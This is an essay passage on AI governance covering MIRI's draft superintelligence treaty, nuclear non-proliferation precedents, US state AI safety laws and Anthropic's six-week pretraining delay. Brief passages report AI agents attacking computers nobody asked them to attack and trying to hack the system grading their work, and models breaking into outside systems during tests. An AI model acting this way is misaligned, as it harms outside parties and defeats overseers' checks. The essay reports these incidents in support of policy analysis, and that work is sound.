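Under the treaty, anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a declared site. Governments would have to register the location, type and number of these chips within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, with serial numbers where possible. Owners would need approval to move them. Even broken chips would count until inspectors had certified their destruction. Large data centres could remain privately owned and stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely.

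Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 chips because a developer with that many would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24. They think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with around 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty with sites below 100. Governments would therefore depend on sales records, compulsory reports and informers to enforce a limit of 16.

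At the declared sites, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work to check that owners had described it truthfully. Engineers might eventually build in controls that let the Executive Council switch off the chips remotely. If inspectors could not tell whether a chip was running banned work, the owner would have to turn it off.

| Who | What the authorities could do | Who would hold the power |
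|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Monitor factories, track every new AI chip, limit yearly production | Technical body and Executive Council |
| Owners of more than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Register and inspect the chips, monitor their use, order owners to turn them off | National governments and technical body |
| Developers using more than 10^22 operations | Review code and data, refuse or pause training | American and Chinese inspectors, technical body |
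| AI researchers | Ban topics, interview people, track their jobs, punish violations | National agencies and technical body, with American and Chinese interviewers |
| Owners of a few chips | Watch sales for signs that somebody is assembling a cluster | National governments |

The last row matters most for the police-state version of the tyranny argument. Inspectors would not visit people who own gaming computers, and nobody would wear anything like Bostrom's freedom tag. Verdon's warning that the enforcers would police "every ounce of compute" therefore does not apply to this draft.

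The limits on research intrude further into people's lives. States would have to ban work on better AI chips and work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching banned research, so a lecturer who had never worked on a frontier model could lose the right to teach part of the subject. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A small agency could keep in touch with that many people, but around 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

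Each state would set its own penalties, which would have to be heavy enough to deter violations. The authors cite as a precedent the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which people could go to prison for disclosing nuclear secrets. In a footnote, they suggest that states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

### Checks on the people in charge

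The mutual veto is the draft's best protection against a world ruler, because neither Washington nor Beijing could turn the institutions against the other. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could act alone to change the thresholds, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Inspectors could not take data away from a training site. Whistleblowers would get asylum abroad and protection from retaliation, which the nuclear treaties do not offer.

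The veto also weakens enforcement. Members could ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to open it within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would first have to agree, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection instead goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. The two powers would have to rely mainly on spies, routine monitoring and defectors to detect each other's violations.

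Other states would have little say. The two founding members could amend the treaty without the others' consent, although they might admit more countries to the council. The rest could make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, which would make leaving impractical for most countries with a modern computing industry.

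Individuals have even less protection. The draft has a procedure for disputes between states, but no independent court where a researcher could appeal if the technical body banned a field of research, or where a company could appeal if the body shut down a data centre. Governments could still use existing AI to spy on their citizens. An authoritarian government could also use its list of AI researchers to harass people it already disliked, and the treaty would give it a respectable reason to keep the list. Scher and colleagues suggest transparency and narrow legal powers as safeguards, but leave most of the details to each country.

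The treaty also has no end date and no test for lifting the restrictions. The paper's discussion suggests conditions such as a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work. Since the council needs a consensus to relax the rules, either superpower could keep the halt in place indefinitely. Requiring members to vote on renewing the treaty on a fixed date would remove that power, but it would also give a reckless government a chance to end the halt too early.

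### The use of force

If somebody pressed ahead anyway, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include hacking, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. That member would need credible evidence that a state or company was trying, or about to try, to build superintelligence. But the definitions treat anyone who exceeds the compute limits without authorisation as having that aim, so evidence of a large illegal training run might be enough. The target could be a country that had never signed, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

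The attacker would have to keep the action proportionate, protect civilians where practicable, publicly explain what it was targeting, and stop once the threat was over. It could not annex territory or use the danger as a pretext for regime change. The Executive Council would review each case, but only after the attack, and the United States or China could presumably block a verdict against itself.

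Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and he now says he would accept a conventional strike even on North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. He distinguishes such strikes from terrorism, which he rejects and thinks could not stop AI anyway. In his view, lawful force comes from a few known sources whose rules people can learn in order to avoid it. He thinks a blunt threat is safer than a polite one because wars often begin when a leader misreads a warning, as he believes Hitler did over Poland and Saddam Hussein over Kuwait.

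A commenter on his essay replied that states can also commit capricious violence, especially when they make exceptions to their own rules. The 2003 invasion of Iraq supports this point. The American and British governments claimed to have good evidence of forbidden weapons, but UN inspectors had not found any, and none turned up after the war. A secret training run would be harder to prove than a chemical weapons factory, since a data centre looks much the same from the air whatever its chips are doing. Yudkowsky's distinction therefore works only if somebody other than the attacker judges the evidence before an attack, which the draft does not require. The most likely harm from this treaty article is a mistaken war, which could be terrible even if it did not create a tyranny.

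### Whether chips are like uranium

Supporters of a treaty often point out that states have controlled uranium for decades without oppressing anybody. One critic, who played a leading role in advising the American government on chip export controls, thinks the comparison fails. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can monitor power stations without monitoring everybody who uses the electricity. Chips are themselves a general-purpose technology, so the critic argues that nobody can control them as tightly as the treaty's supporters want without intruding on the privacy and freedom of all the people and industries that use them.

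The critic spent months looking for a technical method that would block only the most dangerous uses while keeping other uses private, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The critic argues that whoever ran the controls would hold great power over an essential resource. With many democracies weakening, a politician could use that power to stay in office permanently, and the result might be worse than extinction. The critic still supports rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, and some export controls.

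The point about ordinary users has some support. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Most of the chips under supervision would therefore belong to companies and institutions that are not trying to build superintelligence.

But the inspectors in the draft have an easier job than the critic describes. They mainly have to distinguish training a large model from running one, not judge whether each use is harmful. Training currently requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. If inspectors made sure that a data centre had only slow connections, nobody would need to read users' conversations, because the owner could serve a chatbot to millions of people but could not train a successor.

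This works only while existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence by itself. They warned that once AI could do much of the research, states would need more invasive measures to control its use as well as its training. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research suggests that this point is close or has already passed. Inspectors would then have a reason to look at what people ask their models to do, which is what the critic fears. Safety advocates who want a treaty that respects privacy have less time to get one than when MIRI wrote the draft.

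Checking what chips are doing is also difficult when the owner is determined to cheat. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing and publish how much of it goes to making AI more capable. They conclude that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, but that extra audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under strong pressure to cheat. That might be accurate enough for a deal to shift half of a company's computing to other work, but not for enforcing a strict cap. A company with 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, can do about 3 × 10^27 operations in a year. If auditors missed 6 per cent of that, the company could secretly exceed MIRI's cap almost 200 times over. To enforce the cap, inspectors would need physical controls such as slow cables.

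In other respects chips are easier to control than uranium. Many countries have uranium deposits, while advanced chips depend on the short supply chain that Verdon complained about, in which TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. This advantage will last only as long as the bottleneck does, and China is developing its own supply chain. Chip owners also cannot yet rely on built-in controls that would resist a competent state, and Scher and colleagues think good ones would take another two to five years to develop.

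They also list other ways the treaty could fail. A government might run a secret project in a military facility, or a few researchers might find an approach that needs little compute. A member that already had the chips might break the treaty openly and build superintelligence before others could respond. They concede that officials could abuse the monitoring, but argue that the present course is much more likely to end in authoritarian rule, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. They address this reply to readers who expect alignment to succeed, but they themselves think companies are on course to build a superintelligence that nobody controls.

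### Nuclear control since 1945

In June 1946, before most countries could build nuclear weapons, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the most ambitious plan for controlling them to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world and license and inspect the rest. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

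Bertrand Russell welcomed the Baruch Plan but thought people would eventually need a world government. His reasoning resembled Hsu's syllogism about AI, except that Russell advocated such a government and Hsu fears it.

States settled for something much weaker than either man had wanted. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five countries that already had nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being. The other members promised not to acquire any in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty now has 191 members. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, monitors over 700 facilities, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals according to Scher and colleagues. Its inspectors cannot arrest anybody. If they discover a violation, the agency can report it to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

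Yudkowsky writes that in the 1940s and 1950s some people thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting the bomb, and that they were wrong. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged many governments, so the non-proliferation treaty does not deserve all the credit. Even so, two hostile superpowers cooperated for decades to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, and the inspections did not lead to a world state.

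The treaty did not stop every state that wanted the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and they discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency responded in 1997 with a protocol that gives inspectors access to undeclared places in countries that accept it. Its powers grew after a failure, as accelerationists would predict, but they grew by agreement and remained limited to nuclear matters.

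Four failures among more than 190 countries is a good record for a nuclear weapons treaty, but a single failure might defeat a ban on superintelligence. If each of 190 countries independently had a 2 per cent chance of cheating successfully, the chance that none succeeded would also be about 2 per cent. If only ten countries could build the necessary data centres, the chance that none succeeded would be about 82 per cent. The treaty's prospects therefore depend heavily on keeping the number of capable states small, which is why MIRI's draft restricts exports of chip-making equipment even between members.

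Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect states to cheat less than they did over nuclear weapons. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book, they argue that a government that understood superintelligence would see building it as suicide. They concede that a reckless state might gamble if it believed AI had a 95 per cent chance of making it rich and powerful and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. But many experts put the risk closer to 5 per cent than to certainty, and Scher and colleagues themselves cite estimates of around 10 per cent. A treaty would therefore need strong enforcement, because not all its members would fear superintelligence enough to comply without it.

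MIRI's draft falls between the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Unlike the Baruch Plan, it leaves data centres in private hands and lets the superpowers keep their vetoes. But it goes well beyond today's nuclear inspections by controlling research and allowing members to attack outsiders. The nuclear precedent is strong evidence that states can inspect factories and materials without a world government. It is much weaker evidence that they can suppress a line of research for decades, since knowledge of how to build a bomb did spread.

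### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed on very little of this. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. At a White House summit in September 2026, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" while Donald Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two leaders agreed to open a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Scher and colleagues had recommended hotlines between the two governments as an early step. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so American announcements about "super intelligence" may not refer to the machines MIRI wants to ban.

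Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work. The disagreement over civilian AI persisted. The day before Bessent spoke, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

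On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" when it presides over the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

None of these agreements or proposals includes a compute cap, a register of chips or foreign inspectors, so they create no enforcement system that a tyrant could take over. But a promise of human control would not prevent tyranny, because it doesn't specify which humans are in control, so a dictator could easily keep it. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and building up to the full treaty in stages. The two governments could begin by telling each other where their large data centres are and checking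 the lists against satellite images and power records. This would test whether either side can catch the other lying, without requiring anyone to stop training.

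## Licences and safety laws for AI companies

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for companies that build advanced AI, though no government has banned the technology. Officials can enforce these laws without foreign inspectors or surveillance of the public, so the argument that restricting AI would require a police state hardly applies to them. Accelerationists object that even modest rules will leave AI to a few large companies that depend on the government's goodwill.

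### How regulation could create a cartel

In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen compares the demand for AI regulation to the campaign for Prohibition in the United States. Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers supported it because they could profit from selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's comparison, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are company bosses who ask for regulation. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and that these bosses want a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and open-source competitors.

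Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, worked out the danger in more detail a month later. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was answering a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. Many of its authors had ties to OpenAI or Google. Taken together, Howard and Andreessen describe a process with four steps:

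1. Lawyers, tests and paperwork cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so they take a much bigger share of its revenue.
2. If developers need a licence, newcomers have to ask permission to compete, while established companies have the experts and contacts to influence whoever grants it.
3. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, so developers who must give such a guarantee cannot publish their models' parameters. Everyone else has to use AI through services that a few companies control.
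4. Officials can then put pressure on those few companies, which have a lot to lose.

Howard worries most about the third step. People with a full model can retrain it, study it and use it to build the next one, which gives them far more power than people who only have a chatbot. He expects the rich and the unscrupulous to train or steal full models while ordinary people go without. He calls a licensing board "potentially the most powerful group in the world". One of the white paper's authors replied that the paper had acknowledged each of Howard's major points, but also thought his essay had helped people consider the trade-offs.

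David Sacks, an investor who became Donald Trump's adviser on AI, worries about the fourth step. The Western Journal's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'* quotes his warning about "Orwellian AI" that lies to people and rewrites history to suit a political agenda. Fortune (2025) reports that he sees competition between several companies as the protection against this.

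Like Verdon, Howard thinks AI is centralising even without regulation, because better models help their owners build better ones and because Google has its own chips and more data than anyone else. He also argues that governments cannot enforce limits on training, since gamers could pool their computers over the internet. If he is right about enforcement, a licensing law would do less to keep out determined competitors than he fears, though it would still deter anyone who obeys the law.

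Evidence from other industries is mixed. Andreessen points out that the big American banks are now much larger than when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to restrain them. But they had already grown before the act, partly by buying failing rivals in 2008. Far fewer people founded banks after the crisis, but the Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated that low interest rates and a weak economy would have caused at least three quarters of that decline even without new rules. Europe's 2018 privacy law is stronger evidence for Andreessen's view. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites soon used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, and that concentration among those suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Google strengthened its position relative to smaller competitors, although many of the law's supporters had hoped it would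 restrain such large companies.

### What Biden's officials are said to have planned

Andreessen and Horowitz say they heard of the plan for a cartel from the government. Fortune (2024) reported that when they endorsed Trump in July 2024, Andreessen said an order by President Biden would create "an OPEC of AI", a reference to the cartel of oil-exporting countries. The two investors had told officials that regulating AI as a technology might mean banning some kinds of mathematics. According to Andreessen, an official replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to mathematics.

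Andreessen later gave a more alarming account to the podcaster Joe Rogan. Inside Analysis quotes him as saying that officials described "full government control" of two or three large companies. He said they advised him not to fund AI startups because they would not let the startups succeed.

Horowitz's version is slightly different from Andreessen's. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes him complaining that the White House thought it knew "that only a few companies will be able to field big models". That is a forecast about costs, and many engineers shared it. An official who believed it might well have told an investor not to bother with startups, without intending to forbid them. Andreessen's account is correct only if the official did mean to forbid them.

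Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has disputed the story. According to TechCrunch, he said that he had attended meetings with the administration and other companies, and that nobody ever proposed letting only a few companies build AI. His company would have benefited from such a plan, so he had a reason to deny it, and he can speak only for the meetings he attended. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, later said the administration had tried to build institutions that would prepare its successors to manage the technology. He thought officials should understand what they are doing before they intervene.

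Biden's order of October 2023 directed agencies to promote competition in AI and the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. It did not classify any mathematics or require anyone to get a licence. In July 2024 the department's advisers recommended that the government monitor these models but not restrict them for now. The private remarks Andreessen remembers are harder to check than these actions. Officials may have made them, but the remarks did not become policy before Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

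### What lawmakers proposed and passed

Biden's order mainly required AI companies to report to the government. California legislators tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, and New York followed with the RAISE Act.

| Measure | Who is covered | Main duties | Largest penalties | Can officials forbid a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
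| Biden's order (2023, revoked 2025) | Developers using over 10^26 operations, owners of very large clusters | Tell the government about training, security and test results | $10,000 and a year in prison, under an older defence law | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models that use over 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million | Follow a safety plan, hire auditors, be able to shut the model down, withhold it if the risk of mass harm is unreasonable | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for repeat violations | Yes, by asking a court |
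| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers using over 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |

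Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it takes effect in 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028.

SB 1047 came closest to what accelerationists fear. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), Howard urged California to regulate dangerous applications instead of the development of models. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he warned that if the makers of general-purpose tools are liable for what others do with them, only big businesses "with well funded legal teams" can make them. He was criticising an early draft. Legislators later dropped a proposed new agency and weakened the liability rules. Under the revised bill, developers would have had to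 be able to shut down only the copies of a model they controlled, so a company that published a model's parameters would not have had to recall them.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did Andreessen's firm. Anthropic asked for amendments and then gave it cautious support. Most of the largest companies therefore did not act like bootleggers who expected the bill to give them a cartel. Newsom also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. His objection is nearly the opposite of the complaint that the bill would crush startups.

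### Whether small companies are safe

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Fortune (2025) reports that the company's head, Dario Amodei, published a long rebuttal. Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties, and said Anthropic had supported the exemption to protect startups.

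Suppose that complying with a law costs $5 million a year. That is half the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million, 1 per cent for a company that earns $500 million, and 0.01 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. The first step in the accelerationists' argument would describe a serious problem if small companies had no exemption, but with one they pay little or nothing. The compute threshold also protects them, because 10^26 operations cost about $100 million at Matthew Barnett's 2023 price, and a developer who can afford that can probably afford a compliance department.

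Startups could still suffer indirectly, because many build products on open-weight models from much larger companies. If a law made Meta stop publishing its models, even startups exempt from the law would lose them. This was a reasonable objection to early drafts of SB 1047, but it is weaker against SB 53, which lets a company publish a model's parameters as long as it also publishes the required safety documents.

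Matt Perault, who leads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, says in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* that the firm does not want a world without regulation, but opposes rules whose costs outweigh their benefits, especially for small companies. He worries, for example, about SB 813, a Californian proposal to shield developers from some lawsuits if they meet voluntary standards. If the standards are expensive to meet, only the biggest companies will get the protection, so even a voluntary scheme can favour them. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, who fears AI more than Perault does, thought this concern was worth raising with the bill's supporters.

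Accelerationists can also argue that lawmakers will lower the thresholds over time, as Andreessen predicted they would do with a proposed tax on the very rich when he endorsed Trump. So far legislators have both dropped and added requirements. New York dropped its original bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while Illinois added audits. The compute threshold may already be too high, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. SB 53's rules for new models may therefore not cover some of the most capable AI in the world.

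Safety advocates reply that transparency and whistleblower protection make a cartel harder to run. When a company publishes its safety rules, competitors and journalists can hold it to them, and officials gain no power to choose who may compete. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report a catastrophic danger, but it mainly protects people whose job is to manage such risks. An engineer elsewhere in the company who discovered a secret deal with the government might have to rely on other laws.

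This protection matters for Verdon's fear of collusion, because an insider would have to reveal any conspiracy between a few companies and officials to control what the public sees. A different weakness of the disclosure laws is that companies could treat a fine as a cost of doing business. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover, and a much smaller share for the leading companies.

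### A bill written by an AI company

In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A leading AI company was proposing the rules for its own industry, as Andreessen and Sacks had warned would happen.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need a federal court order. Independent evaluators would check the companies, which could pay them as long as the payment did not depend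 on the result.

Safety advocates were furious because they thought the draft too weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House of Representatives in July. Both bills call for outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also require judges to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that it does not tell them to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market.

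Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today. Hashim, however, considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape, and AI that does AI research.

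Anthropic told *Politico* that the draft contained "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, the company promised to rewrite the part about state laws. In December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported that, according to Amodei, some congressional offices had asked for the text. He said his staff had gone beyond their task and that he had not read the text.

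If Anthropic were trying to build the cartel Andreessen describes, it would presumably want strict rules that newcomers could not meet. Cheap auditors and a heavy burden of proof for the government would do little to keep a startup out. The draft also gives officials less leverage over companies, and Hashim thinks Anthropic wanted protection from a hostile administration. The episode therefore counts against the story about bootleggers, but it supports the broader suspicion that companies will try to shape regulation in their own interest. The likely result here was weak oversight that only Congress could strengthen.

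Investors can capture regulators as well. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) describes the firm, which manages $90 billion and favours minimal regulation, as a key adviser to White House officials and Republican congressional staff. CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* mentions that Andreessen sits on the president's council of science advisers. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* reported that Trump had ended Biden's rules and was considering an order, wanted by his Silicon Valley backers, to punish states that regulate AI. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated Andreessen's 2023 essay, objected that Andreessen questions everyone's motives except his own. If a financial interest discredits Anthropic's support for regulation, it equally discredits Andreessen's opposition.

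### Regulating use instead of development

Howard and Perault would rather regulate how people use AI. Howard argues that a model only turns some numbers into others, so developing one cannot hurt anyone until someone connects it to something. He would hold people responsible for harmful applications, make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure places such as chemical laboratories. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he distinguishes releasing a model, which means giving others its parameters, from deploying it, which a company can do internally.

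This distinction helps safety advocates as much as it helps Howard. Labenz worries that companies will use powerful models internally to speed up their own research, with fewer precautions than they take for the public. Rules that apply only to products would miss this. Incidents in 2026 show that the concern is practical: Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models had broken into real outside systems during tests, because a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Howard could call a test a kind of use, but a law that covers internal tests regulates development, at least in part.

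Liability works well for harms that a company can pay for afterwards, but badly for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company many times over, because the owners can lose no more than they invested. Governments need some way to act before a catastrophe of that size happens.

### When developers need permission

Under a true licensing system, developers need an authority's approval before they train or release certain models. In May 2023, Altman asked the United States Senate for an agency that could license the most capable systems and revoke their licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a plan that September. Altman's request fits Andreessen's description of the bootleggers well, although Altman told the Senate two years later that requiring approval before release would be disastrous.

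The accelerationists' objection is much stronger against licensing than against disclosure. Officials can use a safety report to criticise a company, but they can close the business if they control its licence. While the *Washington Post* was investigating the Watergate scandal, President Nixon said privately that the newspaper would have trouble renewing its television licences. His associates then challenged the licences of two of its Florida stations. The *Post* kept them, but its share price fell sharply. An AI company facing the same threat might decide to cooperate.

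Officials can gain leverage over AI companies without a licensing law, however. In *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, Klein and Dean Ball discuss how the Pentagon came to label Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026, after it refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Ball, who had drafted much of Trump's AI plan, was furious with the government. Trump had also ordered federal agencies in 2025 to buy only ideologically neutral AI models, which gives officials some influence over what chatbots tell people. The government used its power as a customer in both cases, so blocking safety laws would not have achieved Verdon's "separation of AI and state".

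Lawmakers who want licences could limit the danger by publishing the criteria in advance, setting deadlines for decisions, letting companies appeal to a court and covering only the few largest projects. But every protection for companies slows down a government that has good reason to act. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and the Commerce Department would then have to argue its case before a judge. If the developer published the model's parameters in the meantime, thousands of people could copy them.

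In an emergency, an American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, and the order normally expires after 14 days. A licensing law could likewise let officials delay a release for 14 days and require a judge to approve anything longer. An official who abused that power could delay a company's release by two weeks, which would be a nuisance in a competitive market but far short of control over the industry.

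## Slowing down alone while rivals continue

An American judge can stop a company in San Francisco from releasing a model, but not a company in Hangzhou. Accelerationists therefore object that even mild restraint puts careful people at a disadvantage. They argue that someone less scrupulous will keep going, build superintelligence first and use it to rule everyone else. Andreessen has the Chinese government in mind, while people at AI companies often say the same about rival companies.

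Slowing down alone leads to tyranny in this way only if the leader's head start is shorter than the delay, the rival keeps racing, and whoever builds advanced AI first gains a lasting advantage.

The objection has much less force against a pause that both sides observe. In Scott Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an opponent of a mutual pause keeps complaining that China would race ahead, and a supporter keeps explaining that China would stop training new models too. The supporter admits that China might refuse, or agree and then cheat. Those are good reasons to worry about whether a treaty would work, but a mutual pause is still a different proposal from a unilateral one.

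### Anthropic's six-week delay

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has been looking for a pace between racing and stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for AI companies to slow down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

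He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers would not have known how to use the time. He wrote that studying the dangers of advanced AI with the models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

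His plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

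In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Amodei still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also cited the benefits of AI, and said he believes people can build it safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

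StanislavKrym (2026) posted the key passage on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. In it Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that an employee would probably expose such a trick. A third pointed out that the company had also moved a significant number of researchers from improving its models to making them safe, which is harder to explain as a pretence.

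Amodei would like an extra year or two for research, but by his figures the American lead over China is usually a year at most. If the United States slowed down alone and China kept its pace, China would catch up before the research was finished. His plan therefore depends on an agreement with China or on something that slows China down.

Dario Amodei wants Washington to work with Beijing on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, and he seems to be counting on both. He supports three bills in Congress, including the Chip Security Act. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei's answer to people who worry about China: the United States has other ways to restrain it, has to weigh that worry against the need for safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and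 often criticises Anthropic, agrees with all three points.

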